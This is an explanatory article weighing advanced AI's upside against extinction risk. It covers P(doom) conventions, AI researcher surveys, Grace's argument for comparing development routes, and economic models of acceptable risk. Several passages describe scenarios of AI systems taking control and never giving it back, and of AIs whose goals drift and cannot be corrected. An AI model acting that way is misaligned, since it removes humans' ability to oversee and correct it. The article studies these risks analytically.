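# Is advanced AI worth the risk when both extinction and utopia are real possibilities?

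## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is "net positive"?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly every task. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, are trying to build it. Many researchers think it could either bring long, healthy lives, material abundance and a flourishing future that lasts a very long time, or kill everyone. People who call advanced AI "net positive" mean that the world is better off with it than without it, taking both possibilities into account.

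Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts in Berkeley, thinks that judgements about whether advanced AI is "net positive" usually rest on the wrong comparison. It is like weighing a 200mph drive to a new job against never taking the job, when you could drive there at normal speed. To follow her argument, readers first need a few definitions and some evidence that people feel both hope and dread about advanced AI.

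### The terms

The upside is the value gained if advanced AI goes very well. The downside includes extinction, meaning that no humans are left, and other disasters that could be just as permanent but leave people alive. For example, AI systems might take control of the world and never give it back, leaving humans with no further say in their own future. Many writers group these outcomes with extinction because nobody could undo them, but someone might reasonably think one much worse than another.

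P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as insiders' slang. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls it "suddenly mainstream" and suspects that people who quote a P(doom) have mostly made it up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom" and others mean permanent disempowerment, so two people who both answer 10% may be worried about different events. The estimates also depend heavily on each speaker's assumptions about how AI development will go.

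To get from probabilities to a verdict, people use expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose there are only two outcomes, extinction, worth 0, and a wonderful future, worth 100, and suppose P(doom) is 10%. Then

expected value = (0.10 × 0) + (0.90 × 100) = 90.

Whether a gamble worth 90 is net positive depends on the baseline, which is the alternative it is compared with. If the baseline is a world that carries on without advanced AI, and that world is worth 40, then building AI is net positive by 50. If the baseline were instead another available option worth 95, the same gamble would be net negative by 5. These values are invented for the example, and in real arguments someone also has to supply them.

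### What AI researchers expect

The best evidence on how experts divide probability among possible outcomes comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025). In October 2023, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a slightly stricter definition of advanced AI.

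Respondents divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The scale ran from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, through mostly good, roughly neutral and mostly bad, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Across the 2,704 answers analysed, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much gloomier forecasts. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, half the figure from the 2016 edition of the survey.

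A chart in the paper shows 800 randomly chosen answers as thin vertical bars, each divided according to how the respondent spread the 100%. The bars run from the most optimistic on the left to the most pessimistic on the right. Some people at both ends seem close to certain, but 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. AI Impacts summarizes this by saying that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome.

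A calculation that weighs only utopia against extinction leaves out most of what machine learning researchers expect. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the average probability that respondents to the 2022 edition of the survey assigned to each outcome: 24% extremely good, 26% on balance good, 18% neutral, 17% on balance bad and 14% extremely bad. The three middle categories make up about three-fifths of the total.

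Advanced AI can be more likely to turn out well than badly without being net positive, because net value also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents for probabilities but not for those values. A respondent might give 60% to "on balance good", 35% to "neutral" and 5% to extinction, and score those outcomes at +10, 0 and −1,000. She counts among the optimists, but her expected value is 6 − 50 = −44. Someone with the same forecast who scored extinction at −100 would have an expected value of +1.

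The question's omissions matter even more here. The team told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and then asked about its overall impact. They didn't ask whether it should exist or specify a route to it, meaning what developers build, how fast, who they are and what precautions they take. One respondent who wrote 5% may have pictured a careful international project and another a reckless race between companies, but their answers look identical in the data. Each figure presumably reflects a mix of the routes that the respondent thought likely, which can't be separated afterwards.

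The survey did touch on one part of a route, its speed. In a separate question the team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers split almost evenly:

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

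In total, 35% preferred slower and 39% preferred faster, with few choosing "much slower". Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This sets aside the common worry that a cautious developer who slows down just lets a reckless one take the lead, so the answers reflect the pace people would like, whether or not it is achievable. They also show that a researcher can expect advanced AI to turn out well and still have a view on how quickly it should come.

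### How far to trust the numbers

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about AI is a different skill from forecasting. They add that when answers vary this widely, only some of them can be close to the truth. They also cite a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts in the same exercise was 3%.

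Wording also affects the answers. Besides the five-way question, each respondent answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." One version asked whether AI advances would cause it. Another asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. The second version covers fewer scenarios than the first, so its probability should be no higher, but its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the broader version, well above the 9% for "extremely bad" in the five-way question, even though the medians match.

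That later study also suggests how much the answers depend on who responds. Its researchers put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, and the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. They attributed the gap largely to who chose to attend. But they had also added a parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded", which comes slightly closer to naming a route and may have raised the answers.

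Worried people may also have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey, since only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. This answers the charge that activists skewed the result fairly well. It answers Thomas Dietterich's complaint less well. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Someone who has barely considered extinction must still give a number when asked for its probability. *Why do Experts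 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lends this some support, finding that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's account of the team's work, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the existential threat is not the main worry for most of them. The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In Grace's survey, too, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

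It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents described other disasters in their comments, and that literal extinction may make up only a small share of what they meant by "extremely bad". Reports that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstate the result.

The data are also three years old, which is a long time in this field. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has announced the results only as "coming soon". More recent evidence concerns how fast AI should be developed rather than the odds of good and bad outcomes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. In 2023, only 35% had wanted a slower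 pace. The questions differ, so the two shares do not establish a trend, but the higher share is consistent with what some people inside the companies were saying by then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states in a single sentence that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" and that this outcome "is not guaranteed". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories are not a random sample, but they are people who build these systems.

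### Leaders who quote odds

Heads of AI companies make the same kind of bet in public. At a Washington conference in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked for his P(doom). He said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). These figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for the middling futures to which surveyed researchers gave most of their probability. Elon Musk, who runs a rival company and has put the risk as high as 20%, said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

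Such remarks reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed and makes the fair point that people inside a laboratory may use "10%" to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would the failure rate of an aircraft.

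Hardly any of these speakers say what their number is conditional on. One exception is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a lecture in which he said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could. Amodei attached no such condition to his 25%.

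## Why does the answer depend on what AI is compared with?

Grace thinks that odds without a condition like Christiano's mislead people about whether AI is worth it. In a blog post, she describes people who see a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia and summarize it as "net positive on AI". She calls this "a kind of wild error".

In her analogy, you are driving to a new job at 200mph. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that you will die in a crash on the way and a 30% chance that the job will radically improve your life. You would slow down rather than call yourself optimistic about the drive because 30 is more than 10. Likewise, the sensible comparison for AI is between the current way of trying to get it and the other ways.

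If life without the job is bleak enough, the driver may be right that the trip is worth a 10% chance of death. But that doesn't justify driving at 200mph, because the job will still be there an hour later. Similarly, showing that a route to advanced AI is better than never building it (a build-or-never comparison) doesn't show that it is better than the other routes (a route comparison). This is obvious once stated, but easy to overlook when nobody has mentioned the other routes.

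Grace suggests several reasons why people overlook it. A list of pros and cons is simpler to think about, and AI is so abstract that people don't notice they are listing the pros of the destination alongside the cons of the first way of getting there that anyone thought of. A driver who listed "better salary" as a pro and "fiery crash" as a con would see at once that the salary comes from the job and the crash from the speed. People also talk as if AI were a single quantity that the world could have more or less of, when developers could build many different things. One commenter on her post sees this mistake everywhere, with people asking whether to do more or less of something when they should ask how to do it properly. Grace also suspects that loose talk about P(doom) contributes.

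### P(doom) for which route?

P(doom) on its own makes it sound as if AI has a fixed chance of causing disaster. Grace would rather people gave P(doom | route), the probability of doom given a particular route to advanced AI, such as scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. She thinks people who give only P(doom) usually have the current trajectory in mind, but leave it unclear whether that trajectory includes their own efforts to change it.

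The bare figure is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each route is:

P(doom) = P(route 1) × P(doom | route 1) + P(route 2) × P(doom | route 2) + …

Someone might think a reckless race is 70% likely and a careful project 30% likely, and put the risk of doom at 13% for the race and 3% for the careful project. Her overall P(doom) is then 0.7 × 13% + 0.3 × 3%, or 10%. If she tells people only the 10%, they can't see that she thinks the race is more than four times as dangerous as the careful project, which would help them choose between the two.

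Some people distinguish the overall risk from the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. In *What Dario Amodei misses in the adolescence*, Shapira asked Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for his P(doom). Stewart put it between 60% and 90% overall, but probably over 90% if superintelligence is built with current techniques. The difference only makes sense if he thinks the world might not build it that way. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), also predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

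Public argument tends to confuse the question of whether AI is worth having with whether companies are building it responsibly. As Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the alarm of September 2026 began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger then put the chance of AI causing extinction at more than 10%. You could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think AI is worth having on the whole, but that would not answer Coxon's objection to how the two companies are building it.

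A bare forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. One commenter on Grace's post says that his P(doom) depends heavily on how he expects the leaders of AI companies to act, and that he expects them to change course as new evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster says 10% partly because she thinks frightened governments will step in. If a minister finds that figure tolerable and decides not to step in, one of the reasons for her estimate no longer holds.

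A high P(doom) doesn't settle the matter for the other side either. *Varieties of doom* imagines someone in 1900 who puts the P(doom) from the greenhouse effect at 20% but refuses to support a ban on industrial machinery, or even on keeping such machines at home. His position is consistent, because he would have to compare a ban with every other way of handling the problem, including some not yet invented, and the 20% estimate doesn't determine the result of that comparison.

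Another commenter agreed with Grace about P(doom | route) but thought her example, scaling up language models, was too vague to be useful. It is vague, because it covers both a single laboratory that tests each model for a year and five laboratories racing each other. The outcome also needs a precise definition. *Levels of Doom* points out that people who talk about "doom" often don't say when to judge whether it has happened.

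Nobody can describe a future route to advanced AI in full, but the description only has to include the options you are choosing between. If you are deciding whether to require outside testing before each release, you need the risk with testing and the risk without it. You may know the difference between these risks better than you know either one, just as you can be sure that brakes make a car safer without knowing how often cars crash. But the choice usually changes other things too. Testing takes time, and if a less careful developer gets ahead in the meantime, the requirement has changed who builds the system as well as how they test it.

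### A worked comparison

In this example, extinction has a value of 0, an ordinary future 1 and utopia 10. These values make a certain ordinary future worth the same as a gamble with a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of extinction, and many people will feel that 10 is therefore far too high. The fast route has the odds from Grace's example, with a 60% chance of an ordinary future. The careful route cuts the risk of extinction to 2%. On both routes, the chance of utopia is one-third if humanity survives. All these figures are invented, and the example treats the world without AI as perfectly safe.

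| Option | Extinction | Ordinary future | Utopia | Expected value if utopia = 10 | Expected value if utopia = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Fast route | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.6 | 300.6 |
| Careful route | 2% | 65.3% | 32.7% | 3.92 | 327.3 |

If utopia is valued at 10, the fast route to AI beats having no AI by 3.6 to 1. People who call the fast route net positive are therefore right, but it is still the worse of the two ways to get AI.

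Two-thirds of survivors' futures are worth 1 and one-third are worth 10, so survival is worth 4 on average on either route. The fast route gives a 90% chance of survival and the careful route 98%, so the careful route's expected value is higher by 0.32. If utopia is worth 1,000, survival is worth 334 on average and the difference grows to about 26.7. A more valuable utopia justifies a bigger risk when the alternative offers no chance of utopia. Here both routes can lead to the same utopia, so raising its value only makes extinction a greater loss. This is why Grace says that people who are bullish about an AI utopia should be less keen on a careless route to it.

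One commenter told Grace he flatly disagreed, because he would take a 50% chance of utopia against a 50% chance of destroying everything "without much further thought". If utopia is worth 10 and destruction 0, that gamble is worth 5, which is more than an ordinary future. Grace can accept this and still ask whether he would take the gamble if someone offered him a 60% chance of utopia and a 40% chance of destruction instead.

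Slowing down has a price too. Suppose the careful route takes longer, and the delay shrinks the whole value of survival by a fraction d. The careful route is still better as long as

0.98 × (1 − d) > 0.90, which means d < 1 − 0.90/0.98, or about 8.2%.

The value of utopia cancels out, so the limit is the same whether utopia is worth 10 or 1,000. Suppose the only downside of waiting is background risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay loses about 1% of the value of survival, well within the limit. At 1% a year, it loses about 9.6%, which is over the limit, so the fast route is better.

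If delay instead loses a fixed amount of value, how much utopia is worth matters again. Waiting is worth a loss of up to 0.32 when utopia is worth 10, and up to 26.7 when it is worth 1,000. Which description fits better depends on whose utopia you are counting. A person who dies during the wait loses all of theirs, while a civilisation that lasts a million years loses very little by starting a decade late.

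Grace's argument favours a different route only if that route exists, it keeps the upside, and the delay is acceptable. She accepts that the other routes might be bad or impossible. For example, restraining projects that risk losing control of AI might lead humanity into some other irrecoverable ruin. But she doubts that people who talk about a trade-off have looked into the other routes and ruled them out. The commenter who expects companies to change course sees no equivalent of normal speed, but thinks that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk. That would still be worthwhile. With a 5% chance of extinction and the same upside for survivors, the expected value is 3.8.

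### Routes that change the prize

In the driving story, the job is the same however fast you drive, but AI may be different. One commenter pointed out that if the chance of doom depends on the route, the chance of utopia presumably does too, and the two may rise and fall together. Some ways of developing AI might make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. In that case, people who slow down would give up some chance of utopia for more safety. The trade-off that Grace calls an error would then be real, though it would be a trade-off between routes.

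This is a serious problem for the example above, because the careful route's lead is small. If that route kept its 2% risk of extinction but its chance of utopia fell to 20%, leaving a 78% chance of an ordinary future, its expected value would drop to 2.78, below the fast route's 3.6. The two routes have equal expected value when the careful one has a 29.1% chance of utopia, only three and a half points below the figure in the table.

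Raising the value of utopia to 1,000 doesn't help, because an ordinary future then counts for almost as little as extinction, and practically all that matters is which route has the higher overall chance of utopia. A route with a 69% chance of extinction and a 31% chance of utopia would have an expected value of 310, beating the fast route's 300.6. A more valuable utopia therefore favours caution only if caution leaves the chance of utopia at least roughly intact. Many people would take the 69% figure as a reason to distrust the assigned values, or expected value itself.

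The commenter added that the choice then depends on people's appetite for risk and how good they think life already is. Many people, especially AI researchers, now live in something close to utopia by the standards of the past, and he wondered why they aren't more afraid of losing it. The calculation supports his point about how good life already is, because if an ordinary future is worth 6 instead of 1, with utopia still at 10, the careful route with only a 20% chance of utopia beats the fast route by 6.68 to 6.6.

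Whether safer routes have less upside depends on what makes them safer. If developers test a model for longer before releasing it, it's hard to see why the model should then do less good. A worldwide agreement to hold back AI could more plausibly reduce the upside. Commenters raised this worry under an earlier post by Grace, *The first future and the best future*, where one suspected that the coordination needed for a delay would reduce people's freedoms and make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. So the variance objection is strongest against routes that need a lot of political control, and much weaker against technical precautions that a developer could take alone.

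### Care when extinction is off the table

The route to advanced AI can also affect how good the outcome is, which can favour caution. In *The first future and the best future*, Grace (2024) argues that care might be worth more than speed even if AI had no chance of causing extinction. Each generation of AI systems shapes the next, so the direction developers take at the start may affect where everyone ends up. She expects events to go quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI is an emulation of a human brain than if it resembles GPT. In her view, humanity could still reach several very different futures, and people who push for speed are asking to take the first one available.

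Without extinction, the fast route in the example is worth 4, with a one-third chance of utopia. If more care raised that chance to 40%, the expected value would be 4.6, and it would be worth giving up as much as 13% of that value for the extra care. The commenters disputed whether care would have such an effect.

One of them, who had studied the history of technology in some depth, asked how going slower produces more care and how care produces a better outcome. Nothing in that history had convinced him that there is a tradeoff between speed and good outcomes. Someone replied that more information usually leads to better choices, that the first design is rarely the best, and that conventions can lock people into a poor one, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

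A better answer came from a commenter who expects mistakes with AI to be much harder to correct than mistakes with other technologies have been. People usually learn to use a new technology by trial and error. If they can't do that with AI, the history of other technologies is a poor guide, and getting the first attempt right matters far more than usual. Another commenter gave an example of how an early choice can become hard to reverse. Money spent on language models can't fund other approaches, and a generation of researchers who have learned nothing else will find it hard to change direction because few people will be left to teach them.

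Even so, this argument is weaker than the one about extinction, because it holds only if early choices have lasting effects and people can tell in advance which choices are better. One commenter doubted that humans could predict a future so unlike the present, let alone steer it, and thought that hesitating would probably do harm once an acceptable outcome was reasonably likely. Most people can agree that extinction should be avoided, but another commenter pointed out that they disagree about what the best future is, so they might spend the extra time without agreeing on which one to aim for.

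### What happens otherwise

Another commenter on the driving post argued that pessimists should be more willing than optimists to gamble on AI, meaning people who are pessimistic about what happens if the gamble is refused. They may expect a less responsible developer to get there first, or a secret project, or a world war. Suppose the real alternative to the fast route is a reckless rival whose AI brings a 30% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of an ordinary future and a 20% chance of utopia. That alternative is worth 2.5, so the fast route is better at 3.6. An optimist who expects researchers to keep finding better ways to control AI should turn down the same gamble, because they can expect better odds later.

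This is correct and follows from Grace's own reasoning, since it compares the fast route with what would actually replace it. But self-described AI pessimists are often pessimistic about the fast route in particular. Stewart puts the risk of building superintelligence with current techniques above 90%, and very few alternatives are bad enough to make that risk worth taking.

Two commenters then argued about whether doing nothing should be part of the comparison. One said that it is hardly ever the best alternative, and that people who treat it as if it were end up reasoning that they must do something, this is something, so they must do this. The other agreed that comparing plans with doing nothing is a bad way to find the best one, but said that people sometimes just want to know whether what they are already doing helps or harms. A researcher deciding whether to stay in a job at an AI company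 might reasonably ask that, though the answer won't tell her how the company should build AI.

Grace's doubt that people have ruled out the other routes doesn't apply to everyone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that without a coordinated global slowdown, the world is left with rival companies and countries developing AI at "breakneck speed". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in this race, and he doesn't think the situation is ideal. If he is right that no such slowdown is available, and nothing in between is either, then comparing AI with no AI is legitimate again. That comparison is also a harder test for AI, because its benefits have to justify all ten percentage points of extinction risk in the example, including the eight that the careful route could have avoided.

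## How much extinction risk would the benefits justify if the only alternative were no advanced AI?

If the only choice is between a fast route and no advanced AI, the most risk worth taking depends on how much better the good outcome would be than ordinary life. The figure for this in the worked example was an assumption, but economists have tried to derive one from the trade-offs people already make between money and the risk of death.

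### The value of a year of life

US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones uses this ratio to compare gains in prosperity with the risk of extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

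The scale also has to reflect the fact that an extra $1,000 matters less to people the richer they are, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of consumption. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, where c = 1 is today's US average:

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ > 1

The curvature γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Death has a utility of 0. Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, so ū is 6 when γ = 1 (log utility) and 7 when γ = 2.

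Suppose AI either kills everyone or makes everyone ten times richer. With log utility, life after a tenfold rise is worth 6 + 2.30 = 8.30 a year, against 6 today. The gamble breaks even when (1 − p) × 8.30 = 6, so the highest acceptable risk p is about 28%. With a curvature of 2, the richer life is worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the limit is 13%. The same sum for other levels of wealth gives these limits:

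| Consumption multiplied by | Log utility | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | Anything short of 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so enough wealth can justify almost any risk. With a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7. An average American already has 6 of those 7 units, so unlimited wealth could add only one, while extinction would take away six. No amount of wealth would therefore justify an extinction risk above one in seven. If an ordinary future is worth 1, as in the earlier example, a future with unlimited wealth is worth only 1.17, far below the values of 10 or 1,000 used there for utopia.

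You could object that AI might raise the ceiling by inventing goods that nobody can buy today, just as someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy modern medicine or electronics. It might also improve life in ways that consumption doesn't measure. But getting richer isn't enough to justify a much larger gamble, so anyone defending one has to appeal to benefits like these.

### When to switch it off

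Jones's first model lets a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, choose how long to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones says that he made up the risk figure for illustration. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. With growth rate g, yearly risk δ and running time T, the planner maximises

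e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

Running the AI for the first year raises consumption by 10% in every future year. It also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Each year of life lost would be worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption for every future year. The gain is larger, so the planner should go ahead. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. The planner should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% annual risk. Living standards would have to rise enormously to reach that point under log utility, but by 57% if utility has a curvature of 2.

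| Curvature | Best running time | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so the planner never switches the AI on, however curved the utility function is. That difference in risk is small by the standards of this field, but with log utility it moves the planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to banning the AI completely.

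The 4% in the table is the risk at the best stopping point, not the most the planner would accept. With a curvature of 2, running the AI for ten years is almost exactly as good as never running it, and the total risk by then is about 9.5%. Running it for nine years would therefore still be "net positive" compared with no AI, even though stopping halfway would be better. This is Grace's point about the 200mph drive, and it holds even in a model where the only choice is how long to run one kind of AI.

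The answer also varies from person to person. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. If AI raised their consumption by 10% a year too, they would want to run it for over five years even at the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI, who are also the ones making the decision, may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

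### Longer lives

Jones's second model is more realistic. The economy grows by 2% a year without AI, and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. Adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once, and AI may or may not halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

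| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption now justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the simple calculation. The figure is lower because the baseline economy grows by 2% a year, which would eventually make people rich without AI, so AI's only benefit is to make them rich sooner.

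Longer life has a much bigger effect because it doesn't have diminishing returns in the same way. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the planner can weigh them directly against each other. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the one before. Their remaining years are worth about 50 of today's (1/0.02). If AI halves their chance of dying, those years are worth about 67 (1/0.015). They could then accept a 25% risk of extinction and break even, because 75% of 67 is about 50. Becoming infinitely rich as well would raise that limit by only about five percentage points.

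For anyone with a curvature of 2 or more, the case for accepting a large extinction risk depends mostly on AI helping people live longer. The 10% risk in Grace's example is too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the maximum acceptable risk at about 97% by assuming even longer lives.

In setting the 25% limit for the medical case, Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75% anyway, the limit falls to about 14%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's own risk is the same. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits.

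Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the planner with a curvature of 2 accepts at most a 3.1% risk of extinction for infinite wealth, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

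### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower limits. They study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and they divide the future according to four probabilities. AI of this kind arrives with probability p₁ and then takes over the world's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are incompatible with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they are compatible at first, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI can't be corrected when circumstances change or its goals drift. This gives

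P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four to 50% gives a P(doom) of 19%. Growiec and Prettner get almost the same result, 20%, from numbers loosely based on Amodei's outlook, in which AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. In the 19% case, transformative AI has a 50% chance of never arriving, so the two forecasts describe very different futures.

In their account, disaster can take several forms. The AI might give human welfare no weight, or it might optimize a measure of welfare that omits something essential, such as oxygen. It might fail to account for the mounting side effects of rapid growth, or stop working after people have come to depend on it. If the AI never takes over, humanity avoids these dangers, but slow human decisions hold back the economy. Only a takeover by an AI that has the right goals and stays correctable brings what they call "cornucopia".

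They then compare total welfare with and without a takeover. Without one, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With a benign one, it grows by between 5% and 40%, and with a malign one everybody dies immediately. The planner breaks even when

(1 − p₃) × welfare in cornucopia = welfare without a takeover.

With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 45% under log utility. At a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but the calculated value is a proportion of 0.0028.) At a curvature of 2, it is about 0.001%. In their model, the planner would also accept an AI takeover that is certain to end in extinction, provided the extinction is at least 196 years away at a curvature of 1.5, or 42 years away under log utility. The second threshold is so short partly because a 3% discount rate gives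 much less weight to the interests of people born later.

The gap between 0.28% and Jones's limits is too large to attribute to caution. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and they set the utility of living at that minimum to zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, against six in Jones's model. People who valued life that highly would rarely accept even everyday risks such as driving. If people instead consumed 50 times the minimum (for example, $40,000 a year against a minimum of $800), the limit would be 8.8%. Curvature still matters enormously after this correction, but the limits are no longer tiny.

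Growiec and Prettner still have a good reason to report results at low curvature. A few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. Log utility may therefore describe their preferences better than those of the people whose lives they are risking.

### If the planner has another option

All these limits apply to a choice between accepting the risk and having no advanced AI. Jones writes that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer, and that calculations like his apply once people can't reduce the risk any further.

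Adding one more option to the simple sum can greatly lower the risk worth taking. With a curvature of 2, the planner would accept a 13% risk for a tenfold rise in consumption if the only alternative were no advanced AI. Suppose instead that a limited, perfectly safe kind of AI could double consumption. Life with it is worth 6.5, and life after the tenfold rise is worth 6.9, so the most risk worth taking to move from one to the other is 5.8%. If another route offered the same tenfold rise with a 2% risk, and took no longer, the planner should refuse any route with a higher risk, whatever the curvature.

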